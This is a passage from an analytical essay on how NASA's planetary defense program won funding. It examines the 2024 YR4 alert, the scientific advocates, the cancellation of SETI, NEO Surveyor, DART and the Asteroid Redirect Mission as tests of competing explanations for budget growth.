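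In 2014 the House passed a bill that repeated the 140-meter mandate and called for a budget that would make it achievable. NASA opened the Planetary Defense Coordination Office in January 2016, and *A History of Near-Earth Objects Research* presents it as a sign of growing concern after Chelyabinsk. According to the NASA Office of Inspector General, its auditors had recommended a formal asteroid program in September 2014, and NASA officials used that recommendation to justify the new office. The two accounts are compatible, since Chelyabinsk may have influenced the auditors too, but officials cited the audit.

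In 2013 the UN Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space endorsed recommendations that led to two international groups. The International Asteroid Warning Network pools data from observatories and orbit specialists, and the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group brings space agencies together to discuss how they would respond to a threat. The endorsement came in the same year as the explosion, which suggests a link but doesn't prove one. The groups, which faced their first real test in 2025, coordinate work that governments pay for separately, so they are another example of new policy without new money.

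### The 2025 alert over asteroid 2024 YR4

A NASA-funded telescope in Chile discovered the asteroid 2024 YR4 on December 27, 2024. Astronomers estimated that it was 40 to 90 meters wide and soon identified a possible collision with Earth on December 22, 2032. On January 27 they put the chance at 1.2%, which raised the asteroid's Torino scale rating to 3, the highest since Apophis.

The odds had now crossed the threshold for a formal notice. The warning network notifies the United Nations when an object more than about 10 meters wide has a chance of more than 1% of hitting Earth, and the UN informs its member states. Since 2017, NASA has had a similar rule requiring it to alert the White House, Congress and other federal agencies. Apophis would easily have met both conditions in 2004, but neither rule existed then. The network sent its notice on January 29, 2025, the first use of the procedure.

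The odds kept climbing, to 2.3% and then to 3.1% on February 18. NASA's *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025) reports that the agency had never before calculated such high odds for any asteroid at least as big as 2024 YR4. The European Space Agency's (ESA) own calculations peaked at 2.8%. One night of new observations then halved NASA's figure to 1.5%, and another cut it to 0.28%. By February 23 it was 0.004%, or 1 in 26,000, and the International Asteroid Warning Network's *Final Notification* (2025) ended the network's alerts about the asteroid the next day.

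ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk* (2025) describes this rise and sudden fall as the expected pattern. Early observations fix an orbit only roughly, so the places where the asteroid could be on a given future date form a long, thin strip. If Earth lies on a strip 100 times as long as the planet is wide, and every position is equally likely, the chance of a collision is about 1%. If more observations shorten the strip to 32 Earth-widths and Earth is still on it, the chance rises to about 3%, although the asteroid's true path hasn't changed. The chance falls sharply only when the strip becomes too short to include Earth. Astronomers had to wait for that in February because a full moon stopped observations for a week, and by then only some of the world's largest telescopes could still see the asteroid.

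The same data did not rule out a collision with the Moon, which could have thrown debris toward Earth. The chance rose to about 4% before the asteroid faded from view. Astronomers had expected to wait until 2028 to see it again, but they found it with the James Webb Space Telescope in February 2026. ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 will not impact the Moon* (2026) reports that the asteroid will miss the Moon by more than 20,000 kilometers.

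The alert peaked about three months before the White House sent Congress its fiscal 2026 budget, which slightly increased funding for planetary defense and cut most other planetary science. The alert may have influenced that budget. NASA's notice went to the Executive Office of the President, which includes the White House budget office. NASA's acting administrator also had to explain the threat to officials from other agencies who were only weeks into their jobs, according to The Space Review's *An asteroid's threatened impact may still impact planetary defense* (2025). On February 14 Jared Isaacman, then in line to run NASA, wrote that much science spending could shrink but that planetary defense seemed "disproportionately underfunded". At the House hearing in May, subcommittee chairman Mike Haridopolos said that public concern about the asteroid had shown planetary defense to be "a matter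 of national preparedness", according to Payload's *Congress Examines NASA's Planetary Protection Duty*.

The details of the budget request suggest that the alert didn't change any of its figures. The small increase was all for NEO Surveyor, which NASA had committed to in 2022, and none was for the ground-based searches that had found and tracked 2024 YR4. Giving up the visit to Apophis would also have been an odd choice if the alert had made the administration more worried about asteroids. According to Universe Today's *NASA's FY 2026 Budget Request has been Released*, the request also spared the Hubble, Webb and Roman space telescopes and the Dragonfly mission to Titan, though no similar scare had drawn attention to them.

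Congress later gave NEO Surveyor extra money as part of a general rescue of NASA science, so that increase is also weak evidence that the alert affected funding. The alert gave members of Congress a good opportunity to hold a hearing, but its effect on the budget, if any, was probably small.

### How far the premise holds

The premise that planetary defense gained funding without a triggering disaster is literally true. Of the six events, only Chelyabinsk injured anyone, and the White House had asked for the larger budget before it happened.

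Asteroids made alarming news every few years from 1989 on, while the program was growing, and these events together may matter more than any one of them. Dreier's separation of policy from funding is also less complete than the two slogans suggest, because mandates can bring in money much later. The 2005 act gave NASA a legal duty that it was visibly failing to carry out. When the White House first proposed a large increase, for fiscal 2011, it cited a new National Research Council report on how to meet that duty. In 2020 the Inspector General's auditors told NASA to request enough money to finish the survey the act required, and the agency later committed itself to NEO Surveyor, by far the largest item in the budget since. If Shoemaker-Levy 9 or Apophis helped create those mandates, it also contributed to NASA's spending decades later.

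That share can't be measured, and it falls well short of a disaster directly causing a budget increase. Planetary defense got its money without mass casualties, but it did have regular, vivid, harmless warnings, so "without a triggering disaster" may suggest more than the record supports. Budgets stayed flat for years after even the most alarming warning, Apophis, so the warnings alone can't explain why the money finally came.

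## Scientific and public support

The argument's third premise is that the program's scientific constituency helped win the funding by turning alarming news about asteroids into requests for money. Its members raise the issue with officials who would otherwise ignore it and supply the expertise to address it. They also defend the budget against people who want to cut it and against an agency that doesn't ask for enough. In planetary defense a handful of people did most of this work, and for years most planetary scientists stayed out of it or wished the money would go elsewhere.

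### The advocates

The campaign began slowly. Clark Chapman, the astronomer who told Congress in 1998 that people could still sleep at night, took part from the start. His *History of the Asteroid/Comet Impact Hazard* (1998) traces the campaign to a July 1981 workshop in Snowmass, Colorado, where NASA gathered astronomers, engineers and military experts to discuss whether asteroids and comets endangered civilization. They wrote a 90-page draft report, but NASA never released it, because the chairman, the geologist Eugene Shoemaker, was too busy with other work to finish it.

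Chapman and the astronomer David Morrison described the workshop's findings in the last chapter of *Cosmic Catastrophes*, a popular book published in 1989. Other scientists were reluctant to hear about the findings. The organizers of a 1988 conference on mass extinctions had first rejected the pair's paper on the modern hazard, then let them present a poster but not give a talk. The journal *Science* later rejected their technical article without sending it to reviewers, and *Nature* published it in 1994.

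Congress was more receptive. Morrison briefed about 25 congressional staff members, including Terry Dawson, who worked for George Brown, a California Democrat on the House science committee. The aerospace engineers of the AIAA were lobbying for a search at about the same time. At Brown's request, Dawson wrote the instruction that made NASA hold its two workshops. Morrison, one of the two people who had raised the issue, chaired the committee that produced the 1992 search plan, the first detailed study of what a search would cost.

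The survey astronomers supplied the rest of the expertise, often with little help from NASA. In 1998 the agency paid a quarter of the cost of Spacewatch, an asteroid search at the University of Arizona, and private donors covered most of the remainder. Eugene and Carolyn Shoemaker said they had no NASA funding in the year they and David Levy discovered the comet that later hit Jupiter. The Planetary Society had paid for searches by the astronomer Eleanor Helin and others for more than a decade, and in 1997 it set up a grant program for asteroid observers.

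With so few advocates, the campaign depended heavily on individuals. After the comet hit Jupiter in 1994, Congress asked NASA for a new search plan, and Shoemaker chaired that committee too. His other commitments delayed the report by nearly a year, to August 1995. By then public excitement had faded, Republicans had taken control of the House, and Dawson was no longer there. NASA advised against starting the survey because money was tight, and Congress held no hearings on the plan.

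Chapman saw no real difference between the parties on the issue. At a hearing in May 1998, Brown and Dana Rohrabacher, the California Republican who chaired the House space subcommittee, both criticized NASA for neglecting asteroids. NASA promised to pursue the goals of Shoemaker's committee and to roughly double its spending on searches, which had been below $2 million a year. This is the clearest case of advocates bringing in money, though many experts thought the goal needed about twice what NASA had promised. Rohrabacher later sponsored the 2005 Survey Act, which is named after Brown.

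The B612 Foundation, a nonprofit that astronauts and scientists set up in 2002, joined the campaign later. Chapman was one of its founders, and the foundation's *New Paper Tackles Misinformation About Asteroid Impacts* describes Morrison as a member of the B612 community. The foundation tried to pay for an infrared search telescope with private donations but could not raise enough.

### The giggle factor

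The advocates' first obstacle was ridicule. People who work on asteroids call it the "giggle factor", the tendency to laugh at a danger that sounds like science fiction. According to The Dish's *From Amnesia To Armageddon* (2013), Don Yeomans, who ran NASA's near-Earth object program, remembered people laughing two decades earlier at the idea that asteroids could be dangerous and asking, "Yeah, when was the last time?" Politicians had reason to avoid the subject. When Vice President Dan Quayle expressed concern about impacts in a speech to the AIAA, columnists and humorists made fun of him.

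Physical evidence did much to change this. In 1991 geologists identified a huge buried crater in Mexico as the likely site of the impact that killed the dinosaurs. In 1994 the comet left Earth-sized black spots on Jupiter that amateurs could see with backyard telescopes. Chapman thinks the comet led the public to see the hazard as a real possibility rather than a theoretical curiosity.

The advocates also gave officials a way to compare asteroids with familiar dangers. A major impact is extremely rare but could kill a large part of humanity. Its average toll over a very long period is hundreds of deaths a year worldwide, similar to that of some ordinary natural hazards. This comparison doesn't determine how much a government should spend, but it is harder to dismiss than a story about the end of the world.

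NASA adopted its first search goal in 1998, but American astronomers were still complaining about the giggle factor two years later, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sometimes the Sky Does Fall*. A program can evidently start while people are still joking about it, at least if it costs only a few million dollars a year.

### Weapons researchers and Mellor's criticism

Astronomers drew some of the ridicule by associating with weapons researchers. NASA's 1992 workshop on deflection met at Los Alamos, the nuclear weapons laboratory in New Mexico. Edward Teller, a leading designer of the hydrogen bomb, attended with his protégé Lowell Wood. Both had promoted the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan to shoot down nuclear missiles, which had lost much of its purpose when the Cold War ended. The organizers kept reporters out, and newspapers then asked whether the weapons researchers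 were looking for a new enemy. The *Wall Street Journal* ran a story with a joking headline about killer asteroids replacing the peace dividend.

In *Colliding Worlds* (2007), Felicity Mellor, who studies science communication at Imperial College London, argued that a small group of astronomers had actively promoted the idea that an asteroid might destroy civilization. They had also met repeatedly with missile-defense researchers, despite their own worries about weapons in space. In Mellor's view, the astronomers were working within a familiar story in which technology saves the world from a threat in the sky. Because that story ends with a weapon, she argued, it drew them toward the people who built weapons, and it helped make war in space look legitimate.

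Chapman's history, published nine years before Mellor's article, describes the same meetings from a participant's perspective. According to Chapman, the astronomers at Los Alamos argued with the weapons researchers. Wood had claimed that small, frequent impacts were very dangerous, which would have suited technology designed to shoot down missiles. Chapman and Morrison answered that small objects burned up harmlessly and that only those wider than about 1.5 kilometers were a serious concern. Chapman refused to be listed as a coauthor of the workshop's report and had his objections printed in an appendix to its proceedings. He thought the search was worth funding but keeping weapons ready on the launch pad was not, and that many other hazards were more urgent. The astronomer Carl Sagan went further and worried that someone could use deflection technology to aim an asteroid at Earth.

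These disputes are evidence against the idea that the astronomers simply went along with the weapons researchers. (The Chelyabinsk explosion later showed that the astronomers had been too dismissive of small objects, though it didn't justify shooting at them.) But Mellor was right that the two groups kept working together. Morrison and Teller wrote a book chapter together, and two military officials, Pete Worden and Stuart Nozette, helped get money for some of the search telescopes. In mid-1998 LINEAR, a search program with military backing, made more than half of the world's discoveries of near-Earth objects.

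The charge of exaggeration is harder to assess, because the astronomers' central claim, that a large impact could threaten civilization, has held up. Some scientists accept that overselling the hazard is a problem. *Preventing and Correcting Spread of Misinformation About Near-Earth Objects* (2026), by Mark Boslough, Morrison and others, lists "overpromotion" as a source of misinformation in the field and argues that planetary defense can't succeed without public trust. The paper does not answer Mellor's point about weapons.

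The alliance brought the searchers useful telescopes but little money. According to reports at the time, the large military programs proposed against asteroids had gone unfunded, and in 1997 President Clinton vetoed money for Clementine 2, a military asteroid mission. The alliance also hurt the searchers' standing with NASA, which wanted little or nothing to do with the subject in the early 1990s. Chapman blames the controversy over Teller's ideas, along with the giggle factor, for NASA's attitude.

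### Why public approval did not bring money

Few Americans knew about the asteroid hazard when the campaign began. In a poll that the psychologist Paul Slovic reported in early 1993, only 25% had heard of it. Thirty years later, 6 in 10 told the Pew Research Center that monitoring asteroids that could hit Earth should be a top NASA priority, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General. The auditors pointed out that NASA missed the deadline for the 140-meter goal despite this support. Public support also did not protect the survey budget from inflation.

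Marcia Smith, then a space analyst at the Congressional Research Service, explained this kind of gap in *Confronting Political Realities* (Smith, 1980). She wrote that people will readily agree to spend a dollar of their taxes on a space project when asked about it alone, but may answer differently if the other choice is to keep the heat on for people who can't pay their winter bills. Similarly, a NASA administrator can sincerely support a small program and still leave it out of the budget when the alternative is a mission to Jupiter. The Pew result shows that people value asteroid monitoring, but it doesn't show what they would give up for it.

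Public opinion can change votes when people act on it. Smith's example was Clinton Anderson, chairman of the Senate space committee in 1971, who had been known to support a planned supersonic airliner. He voted against it and explained that he had read his mail, which opposed the plane by 78 to 8. Voters are much less likely to write to a senator about an aging asteroid camera, because they don't notice it and it doesn't harm them. Broad approval may still help by making asteroid work an unattractive target for politicians looking for waste.

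### Planetary scientists and NEO Surveyor

Planetary defense did not have a scientific constituency, if that means the support of a whole discipline. Wesley Huntress, who ran NASA's space science in the mid-1990s, saw asteroid searches as competition for the basic research he favored. NASA invited proposals for search grants in 1992 with a reported $1.5 million to spend, but it had less than $500,000 left when it made the awards the next year. The money came from a program of about $10 million a year that also paid for telescope studies of planets, moons and comets. Many of the astronomers competing for that money thought the program shouldn't fund searches, because searches weren't basic research.

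This attitude lasted. The NASA Office of Inspector General found that planetary defense was the only one of the four offices in NASA's planetary science division doing applied science, meaning work with a practical purpose. The others explore the solar system to answer scientific questions. The auditors cited evidence from several scientific papers, the National Academies and an advisory group on asteroids that planetary defense had been at a disadvantage in mission selection, funding and research. Some scientists thought scarce money should not go to applied work at all.

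The NEO Surveyor telescope began as NEOCam, a proposal led by the astronomer Amy Mainzer. Her team entered it several times in NASA's Discovery program, where groups of scientists compete to fly relatively inexpensive missions. In 2017 it lost to Lucy and Psyche, two missions to asteroids that pose no danger to Earth. Reviewers look for new scientific knowledge, so a telescope that mainly counts dangerous objects will have trouble beating the first visit to a metal-rich asteroid, even if the count matters more to public safety.

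NEOCam moved ahead only when NASA stopped making it compete with science missions and could pay for it from planetary defense's own budget line. A 2019 National Academies study endorsed a space-based infrared telescope, and NASA's then administrator, Jim Bridenstine, strongly supported it. *Planetary Decadal Embraces Planetary Defense, Endorses NEO Surveyor*, a 2022 article from SpacePolicyOnline.com, credits the study and Bridenstine with breaking the deadlock and reports that NASA reworked NEOCam into NEO Surveyor in September 2019. (The auditors date the change to 2020.) Scientists helped as members of an expert panel studying how to find hazardous asteroids, but their colleagues had not changed their minds about what counted as good science.

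The separate budget line did not protect the telescope for long. In May 2021 NASA expected it to cost between $896 million and $991 million and to launch in the first half of 2026. Ten months later the White House requested $39.9 million for it for fiscal 2023, less than a quarter of what NASA had planned, and proposed a two-year delay. Mainzer called the request "a complete shock" and said the project had no technical difficulties. The White House proposed the cut while requesting the largest science budget in NASA's history. Pam Melroy, NASA's deputy administrator, said the agency "had to set our priorities".

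A few weeks later the planetary scientists' ten-year plan endorsed the telescope. Scientists use these plans, which the National Academies call decadal surveys, to tell NASA which missions their field wants most. Earlier plans had left out planetary defense, mainly because some scientists did not regard it as science. This one covered it because NASA had explicitly asked the committee to. The field's formal support came more than two years after NASA had decided to build the telescope.

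NEO Surveyor received more than twice the amount requested but only about half of what was originally planned. In November 2022, NASA committed to a cost of $1.6 billion and a launch by June 2028. The auditors blame unstable funding for much of the cost increase. The project didn't have enough money to do everything, so it worked on the riskier parts of the instrument and put off the spacecraft. That meant renegotiating contracts, which added $136 million to the cost.

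The delay was a poor way to save money. The White House's 2022 proposal would have cut planned spending by about $213 million over the four years to 2026, while the estimated total cost rose by more than $600 million. Part of that rise may reflect a better estimate, because NASA made the first one before the preliminary design was complete. The supporters who helped get the mission approved were unable to keep its funding on schedule.

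### The search for extraterrestrial intelligence

NASA's search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI), which used radio telescopes to listen for signals from other civilizations, is even harder to reconcile with the premise. Congress canceled it although respected scientists supported it and it cost very little. The historian Stephen Garber describes the cancellation in NASA's *Archaeology, Anthropology and Interstellar Communication* (2015).

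Planetary defense and SETI had several supporters in common. Barney Oliver, a Hewlett-Packard executive who later became deputy chief of NASA's SETI office, sat on the 1980 panel that suggested NASA study the asteroid hazard. George Brown called SETI "valid science". Sagan got 70 scientists, including seven Nobel laureates, to sign a petition for a worldwide SETI search, and National Academies panels endorsed SETI in 1982 and 1991. At its peak, SETI cost $12.25 million a year, less than 0.1% of NASA's budget.

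Congress repeatedly attacked NASA's SETI program. In its fiscal 1979 budget request, NASA asked for $2 million for the search, including the first separate budget line for SETI. Senator William Proxmire gave the program his "Golden Fleece" award for wasting public money. The House committee at first cut only $1.4 million, because its staff couldn't find the other $600,000 in NASA's three-volume request, but Congress ultimately refused the whole amount. Smith thought the separate line may have been the critical mistake, because it exposed SETI to public scrutiny before it had enough support.

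In 1981 Proxmire persuaded Congress to cut off SETI's funding for the following year. Sagan then talked him out of his opposition, and the funding came back in fiscal 1983. The budget stayed small until the end of the decade, then grew from $4.4 million in 1990 to $11.5 million in 1991 as NASA prepared for a ten-year search. Representative Silvio Conte said that anyone who wanted evidence of aliens could buy a tabloid for 75 cents. Congress made NASA give the project a duller name, the High-Resolution Microwave Survey, but the jokes continued. Veggeberg reported in *NASA Search For Extraterrestrials Faces Uncertain Funding Future* that Representative John Duncan got the House to vote against the program in 1992 after telling members that the Associated Press had described it as "a search for space aliens".

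The Senate saved the program that year, and the search began on October 12, 1992. On September 22, 1993, Senator Richard Bryan of Nevada proposed a last-minute amendment to end it. The Senate agreed, and House and Senate negotiators kept the cut, leaving $1 million to shut the program down. Bryan had refused to meet SETI's scientists, so nobody could persuade him the way Sagan had persuaded Proxmire. Daniel Goldin, NASA's administrator, later told KQED that he had known little about the program and was caught off guard.

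Garber gives several reasons for the cancellation. Congress was looking for easy cuts to reduce the deficit, and ridicule had made SETI an easy target. NASA had just fought hard to save the space station and had little political strength left to defend a small program. SETI also belonged to no single discipline. Biologists and astronomers never fully embraced it, many radio astronomers saw it as a distraction, and some planetary scientists resented its move into their division. Its low cost was also a weakness. The SETI team built much of its own equipment, so no large aerospace company had a contract to protect and few members of Congress had jobs in their districts at stake.

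Asteroid searches in 1993 had many of the same weaknesses as SETI. People laughed at them, most planetary scientists were indifferent or hostile, and no large contractor depended on them. NASA's leaders arguably liked them less than SETI, since Huntress publicly supported SETI while doing as little as he could about asteroids. Scientific backing and low cost therefore can't explain why the SETI program disappeared and the asteroid program grew.

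One likely reason is that asteroid searches protect people. Representative Ronald Machtley had objected to SETI, saying the country could not "spend money on curiosity" during a deficit. That argument works poorly against a search for objects that could destroy a city. Asteroid hunters also find new asteroids every year. SETI's scientists, as the astronomer Jill Tarter complained, had to ask for more money after each search that found nothing, and they couldn't calculate the odds that the next one would find anything.

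The asteroid searches may also have survived the early 1990s because few people in Congress noticed them. They were a few small grants inside a larger research program, while SETI had a name, a launch ceremony and a ten-year cost of $100 million. A separate budget line later helped NEO Surveyor because its main rivals were other NASA missions. SETI's most dangerous opponents were in Congress, and a separate line made the program easier for them to target.

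After the cancellation, private donors gave the nonprofit SETI Institute $7.5 million to continue part of the search, but the survey of the whole sky ended. Planetary defense didn't have a budget as large as SETI's until 2012. Within a few years it was also paying for DART. The Applied Physics Laboratory in Maryland built the spacecraft, so it had a direct interest in the program's budget. No large contractor had ever had such an interest in SETI's.

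## Usefulness to other programs, laboratories and states

The Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) would have gained from a contract like DART's even if nobody there had worried about asteroids. A constituency wants the work done because it cares about the risk, while a host program gains from the work whatever its managers think of the risk. A laboratory or a state's members of Congress can gain in the same way. An astronomer might want a better asteroid catalog to warn cities, and someone planning a trip for astronauts might want it to pick a destination. If NASA canceled the trip, only the astronomer would still need the catalog.

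The arguments for a thorough asteroid search were the same in 2010 as in 2005, when Congress ordered one, so they can't explain why the White House waited five years to ask for a large increase in funding. Dreier thinks the money came when asteroids became useful to somebody else. The beneficiaries, in Dreier's account, were NASA's human spaceflight program in the fiscal 2011 budget, a plan to move an asteroid in the fiscal 2014 budget, and, from 2017, the Maryland laboratory that built DART.

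### Astronauts and the fiscal 2011 request

In 2009 the Obama administration appointed a committee to review Constellation, NASA's late and over-budget program to return astronauts to the Moon. The committee called the program unsustainable and proposed a "flexible path" that could include a visit to a near-Earth asteroid. In its February 2010 budget request, the White House asked Congress to cancel Constellation and provide $20.8 million for the asteroid search, up from $3.8 million the year before. In its justification, NASA referred to asteroids and comets "which may be destinations and resources for our exploration of the solar system".

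That wording supports Dreier, but officials also justified the money in other ways. The White House's budget chapter on the agency, *National Aeronautics and Space Administration*, lists the increase under science, as money to detect asteroids that might endanger the Earth. The chapter's long passage on human spaceflight doesn't mention the search. NASA's science directorate wrote that the extra $16 million a year would speed up the detection of objects smaller than 1 kilometer, according to a March 2010 blog post, *Update on NASA FY2011 budget and NEO funding*.

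According to the blog post, NASA planned to use the money to analyze data from an infrared space telescope, collect asteroid data from Pan-STARRS, keep the radars at Arecibo and Goldstone running, and study new telescopes on the ground and in space. Three years later, NASA's *FY 2014 President's Budget Request Summary* listed almost the same activities and attributed them to the findings of the National Research Council, which conducts studies for the National Academies. A better catalog would have helped astronauts choose a target, but none of this work depended on sending them there.

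The study behind that list was the National Research Council's *Defending Planet Earth* (2010), which Congress had required in the report accompanying NASA's fiscal 2008 appropriation. It found that NASA didn't have the resources to reach the 140-meter goal by 2020 and set out two ways to finish by 2030, a faster one with a space telescope and a cheaper one with large ground-based telescopes. The increase can therefore be traced from the 2005 law through the study to the request, without human spaceflight as a cause. Dreier acknowledges that the request cited the study but gives more weight to human spaceflight. The timing doesn't show which mattered more, because the spaceflight committee's report and an interim version of the study both came out in 2009, early enough to influence the request.

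When the White House asked for the money in February 2010, there was no firm plan to send astronauts to an asteroid. Asteroids were one possible destination among several, along with the Moon and Mars. President Obama announced the goal of visiting one in a speech on April 15. In *Prepared Statement By NASA Administrator Bolden at a House Hearing*, Bolden later cited that speech as the origin of the mission.

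Later accounts disagree about why the program grew. The NASA Office of Inspector General says it grew in response to the 2005 mandate. According to SpacePolicyOnline.com's *NASA IG*, an article about the office's 2014 audit, the budget reached $20 million because of direction from Congress, and only the later doubling was for the asteroid-moving mission. The president's science adviser told Congress in March 2013 that the fivefold increase since 2009 showed how highly the administration valued protecting the planet (Holdren (2013), in *Prepared Statement By OSTP Director Holdren at a House Hearing*). He had good reason to stress protection, since the hearing was about asteroid threats and took place a month after Chelyabinsk. But he also said that the search would help find targets for astronauts, and that a crewed visit would help with deflection.

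Human spaceflight probably made the 2011 request easier to approve, but the evidence doesn't show that the White House would have left the search at $4 million without it.

### Moving an asteroid to the Moon

Dreier's explanation fits the fiscal 2014 request much better. In April 2013 NASA proposed the Asteroid Redirect Mission, in which a robotic spacecraft would capture a small asteroid and move it into orbit around the Moon for astronauts to visit. NASA first had to find an asteroid about 7 to 10 meters across on a suitable orbit. In the same budget request, NASA proposed doubling spending on the asteroid search and wrote that the results would "support the proposed mission to retrieve an asteroid". Space.com's *NASA Asteroid Search Program Needs More Structure, Audit Finds* also describes the doubling as part of NASA's wider asteroid initiative.

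The increase is hard to attribute to planetary scientists. The request for their division was 19% below what it had received in 2012, while the asteroid search got twice as much as before. Chabot (2023) notes in *Planetary Defense Spacecraft Missions* that their ten-year plan from 2011 referred readers to the National Research Council's study for anything on the impact hazard.

NASA's projections for later years are even more telling. The agency requested $40.5 million for 2014 but projected only $20.5 million for each year from 2015 to 2018. If the White House had decided that the country needed a faster search for dangerous asteroids, it would have had little reason to stop after one year, with about 90% of the objects above 140 meters still undiscovered. A single year of extra searching makes more sense as a way to find a target for one mission. (NASA calls such projections "notional",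 and they may simply have been placeholders.)

The asteroid-moving mission needed smaller asteroids than the ones Congress had told NASA to find. An object 10 meters wide usually breaks up high in the atmosphere and does no harm. Telescope time helps find asteroids of every size, so much of the money served both purposes. But the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Efforts to Identify Near-Earth Objects and Mitigate Hazards* (2014) found that managers couldn't explain how the projects they contributed to, including this mission, advanced the program's own goals.

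Lindley Johnson, a former Air Force officer who took over NASA's asteroid program in 2003, gave Dreier some support in The Planetary Society's *We're entering a new era of planetary defense* (2021). Dreier suggested that NASA's interest in sending people to an asteroid had helped the program gain resources. Johnson agreed, but then talked about awareness rather than budgets. He said many people at NASA had thought of asteroids as science fiction, and learned from the astronaut plans that some pass close to Earth. Dreier's question was leading, but Johnson's answer suggests that a host can also give a program colleagues who take it seriously.

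### DART and the Applied Physics Laboratory

DART's backers included APL, a laboratory that needed projects. Andy Cheng, a scientist there, had the idea of hitting an asteroid's small moon instead of an asteroid traveling alone. The moon orbits so slowly that a small spacecraft could change its orbit enough for telescopes on Earth to measure.

In December 2016 the European Space Agency's member states declined to fund the spacecraft that was supposed to observe DART's impact. Early in 2017 Cheryl Reed, DART's project manager, said the mission could not enter its next phase until Congress settled NASA's budgets for 2017 and 2018, according to Space.com's *Future of Asteroid Intercept Mission Depends on Congress*. Over those two years, Congress gave planetary defense $36 million more than the White House had requested. NASA first formally proposed DART in its fiscal 2019 budget request.

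Dreier thinks Congress acted early mainly because of jobs in Maryland. APL was finishing the Parker Solar Probe, which launched in 2018. It was contributing to a mission to Jupiter's moon Europa but had no planetary mission of its own to manage next, and DART gave its engineers one. The laboratory lobbied Congress and NASA for the project, and it let NASA centers test their own technology on the spacecraft, so they too wanted it to fly.

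This explanation is plausible, but Dreier writes only that the congressional interest "likely" came from the laboratory's role, and cites no member of Congress who gave that reason. The extra money for 2017 may not have been special treatment. Congress gave planetary science as a whole almost 22% more than the White House had requested, and planetary defense 20% more, according to figures in Space.com's *NASA Receives More Than $19.6 Billion in 2017 Omnibus Spending Bill*. Planetary defense's 2018 funding, 52% above the request, is better evidence of interest in DART.

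Johnson gave other reasons for the mission's approval. Its target, the asteroid pair Didymos and Dimorphos, would pass close to Earth in the fall of 2022 and would not offer a similar chance until the 2060s. The Europeans were still interested, and DART was cheap for a planetary mission. These reasons help explain why NASA wanted DART, while jobs in Maryland may explain why Congress paid for it before NASA asked. The laboratory needed the contract, but it could also care about the risk, and one of its own scientists had devised the test.

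DART cost $57.1 million in 2017 and 2018, but Congress had added only $36 million, so part of the money came from the surveys.

### How well the explanation holds up

Dreier's argument is based on timing, the wording of budget documents, and a 2023 interview with Thomas Zurbuchen, who ran NASA's science directorate when the agency took on DART. Dreier works for the Planetary Society, which lobbies for planetary defense and so has an interest in crediting advocacy. Dreier instead credits NASA's internal needs, so the conclusion isn't obviously self-serving. But Dreier also offers it as advice on how to sell a program, and simpler advice is more appealing.

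Timing is weak evidence here because NASA does so many things that almost any increase in a small budget will coincide with some larger program's change of plans. A historian who knows when the money arrived can go back and find a larger program to credit. A fairer test is to look for counterexamples, either a larger program that had a use for planetary defense but brought it no money, or a budget increase that no larger program helps explain.

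Usefulness to other programs did not always bring the funding requested. Weapons researchers in the early 1990s were as eager as anyone to take on planetary defense work, yet the large programs they proposed went unfunded. In 2011, plans to send astronauts to an asteroid were in place, but the search for asteroids still received well under half of what the White House had requested.

NEO Surveyor, the largest item in the budget, is the main example of a project whose funding didn't obviously depend on the needs of another program, laboratory or state. It will cost nearly five times as much as DART, and no astronauts needed it. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory benefits from managing the project, but Dreier doesn't argue that the laboratory's needs determined when the telescope got funded. The 2005 mandate, the 2019 National Academies study and the separate budget line explain the funding better.

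The alignment explanation therefore works best for the doubling in 2014 and for DART's early funding. Alignment and the mandate both help explain the 2011 request, but alignment explains little about the largest item. The Planetary Society is suitably cautious in its slides, saying that growth came "mostly" at NASA's behest.

### When the asteroid-moving mission ended

The Asteroid Redirect Mission is a rare case that shows what happens to a program after the larger project supporting it ends. In March 2017 the Trump administration announced plans to cancel the mission. Congress initially let NASA keep working on some of the mission's technology, but the agency closed the project later that year. If the asteroid search had depended entirely on the mission, its funding should have fallen back toward the $20.5 million that NASA had once projected.

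The fiscal 2018 budget request that dropped the mission still included $50 million for planetary defense, as much as the year before. In 2025, spending on surveys and other work remained well above the level NASA had projected, even after adjusting for inflation.

The program was well established by then. It had funded fewer than 20 projects from 2002 to 2009, but by 2013 its one manager oversaw 64 grants, contracts and other awards, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General. Each award gave an observatory or research team a reason to defend the program. NASA had also opened its coordination office more than a year before the White House moved to cancel the mission. In December 2016 the White House published a national strategy for near-Earth objects, and the next administration kept the strategy and added an action plan in 2018.

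The separate budget line followed in fiscal 2018. Dreier notes that it put planetary defense on the same level as NASA's programs for exploring Mars. According to Johnson, it also let the program submit its own budget requests and so plan for a spacecraft. But it protects the surveys less well, because it covers all of planetary defense and managers can still favor a spacecraft over the surveys.

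A legal duty alone would not have been enough, since the 2005 law at first brought in no money. The law probably mattered more once the budget had grown, because anyone who proposed cutting it back to the old level would have been asking NASA to fall further behind on a duty it was already failing to meet.

These protections arrived within about two years of one another, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed. DART also arrived as the asteroid-moving mission was ending, so the program as a whole was never without a sponsor. Ordinary budget inertia may also have helped preserve the funding. Still, the record suggests that a program may need a host to start growing but can keep much of what it has gained after the host leaves. The survey budget held steady during this period but did not grow.

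### Zurbuchen, Johnson and the 2010 plan

Dreier also thinks that individuals made a difference, and Zurbuchen is the clearest example. In September 2019 he announced, in *Planetary Defense Strategy* (Zurbuchen 2019), that NASA would run planetary defense missions more like weather satellites than like a science-driven line of missions. They would have a practical job to do and include only as much science as that job required. This policy put into practice the National Academies' advice from three months earlier that NASA should not make important planetary defense missions compete with science missions.

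Zurbuchen's record also shows how much NASA's selection rules mattered. In January 2017, a few months after he took over the science directorate, NASA passed over NEO Surveyor's predecessor. He backed the telescope less than three years later, once it no longer had to win a science competition. His support was useful because he had the authority to change how NASA judged the project, but it did not mean he wanted planetary defense to rival NASA's larger programs. In an interview published by Frontline, he compared planetary defense's $150 million a year with a proposed $2.5 billion for Earth science and said NASA would spend more if a threat appeared.

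Johnson had promoted planetary defense since the early 1990s, and he ran NASA's program for about seven years before the White House asked for a large increase in its budget. A committed manager could keep the search going on $4 million a year but could not make the budget grow.

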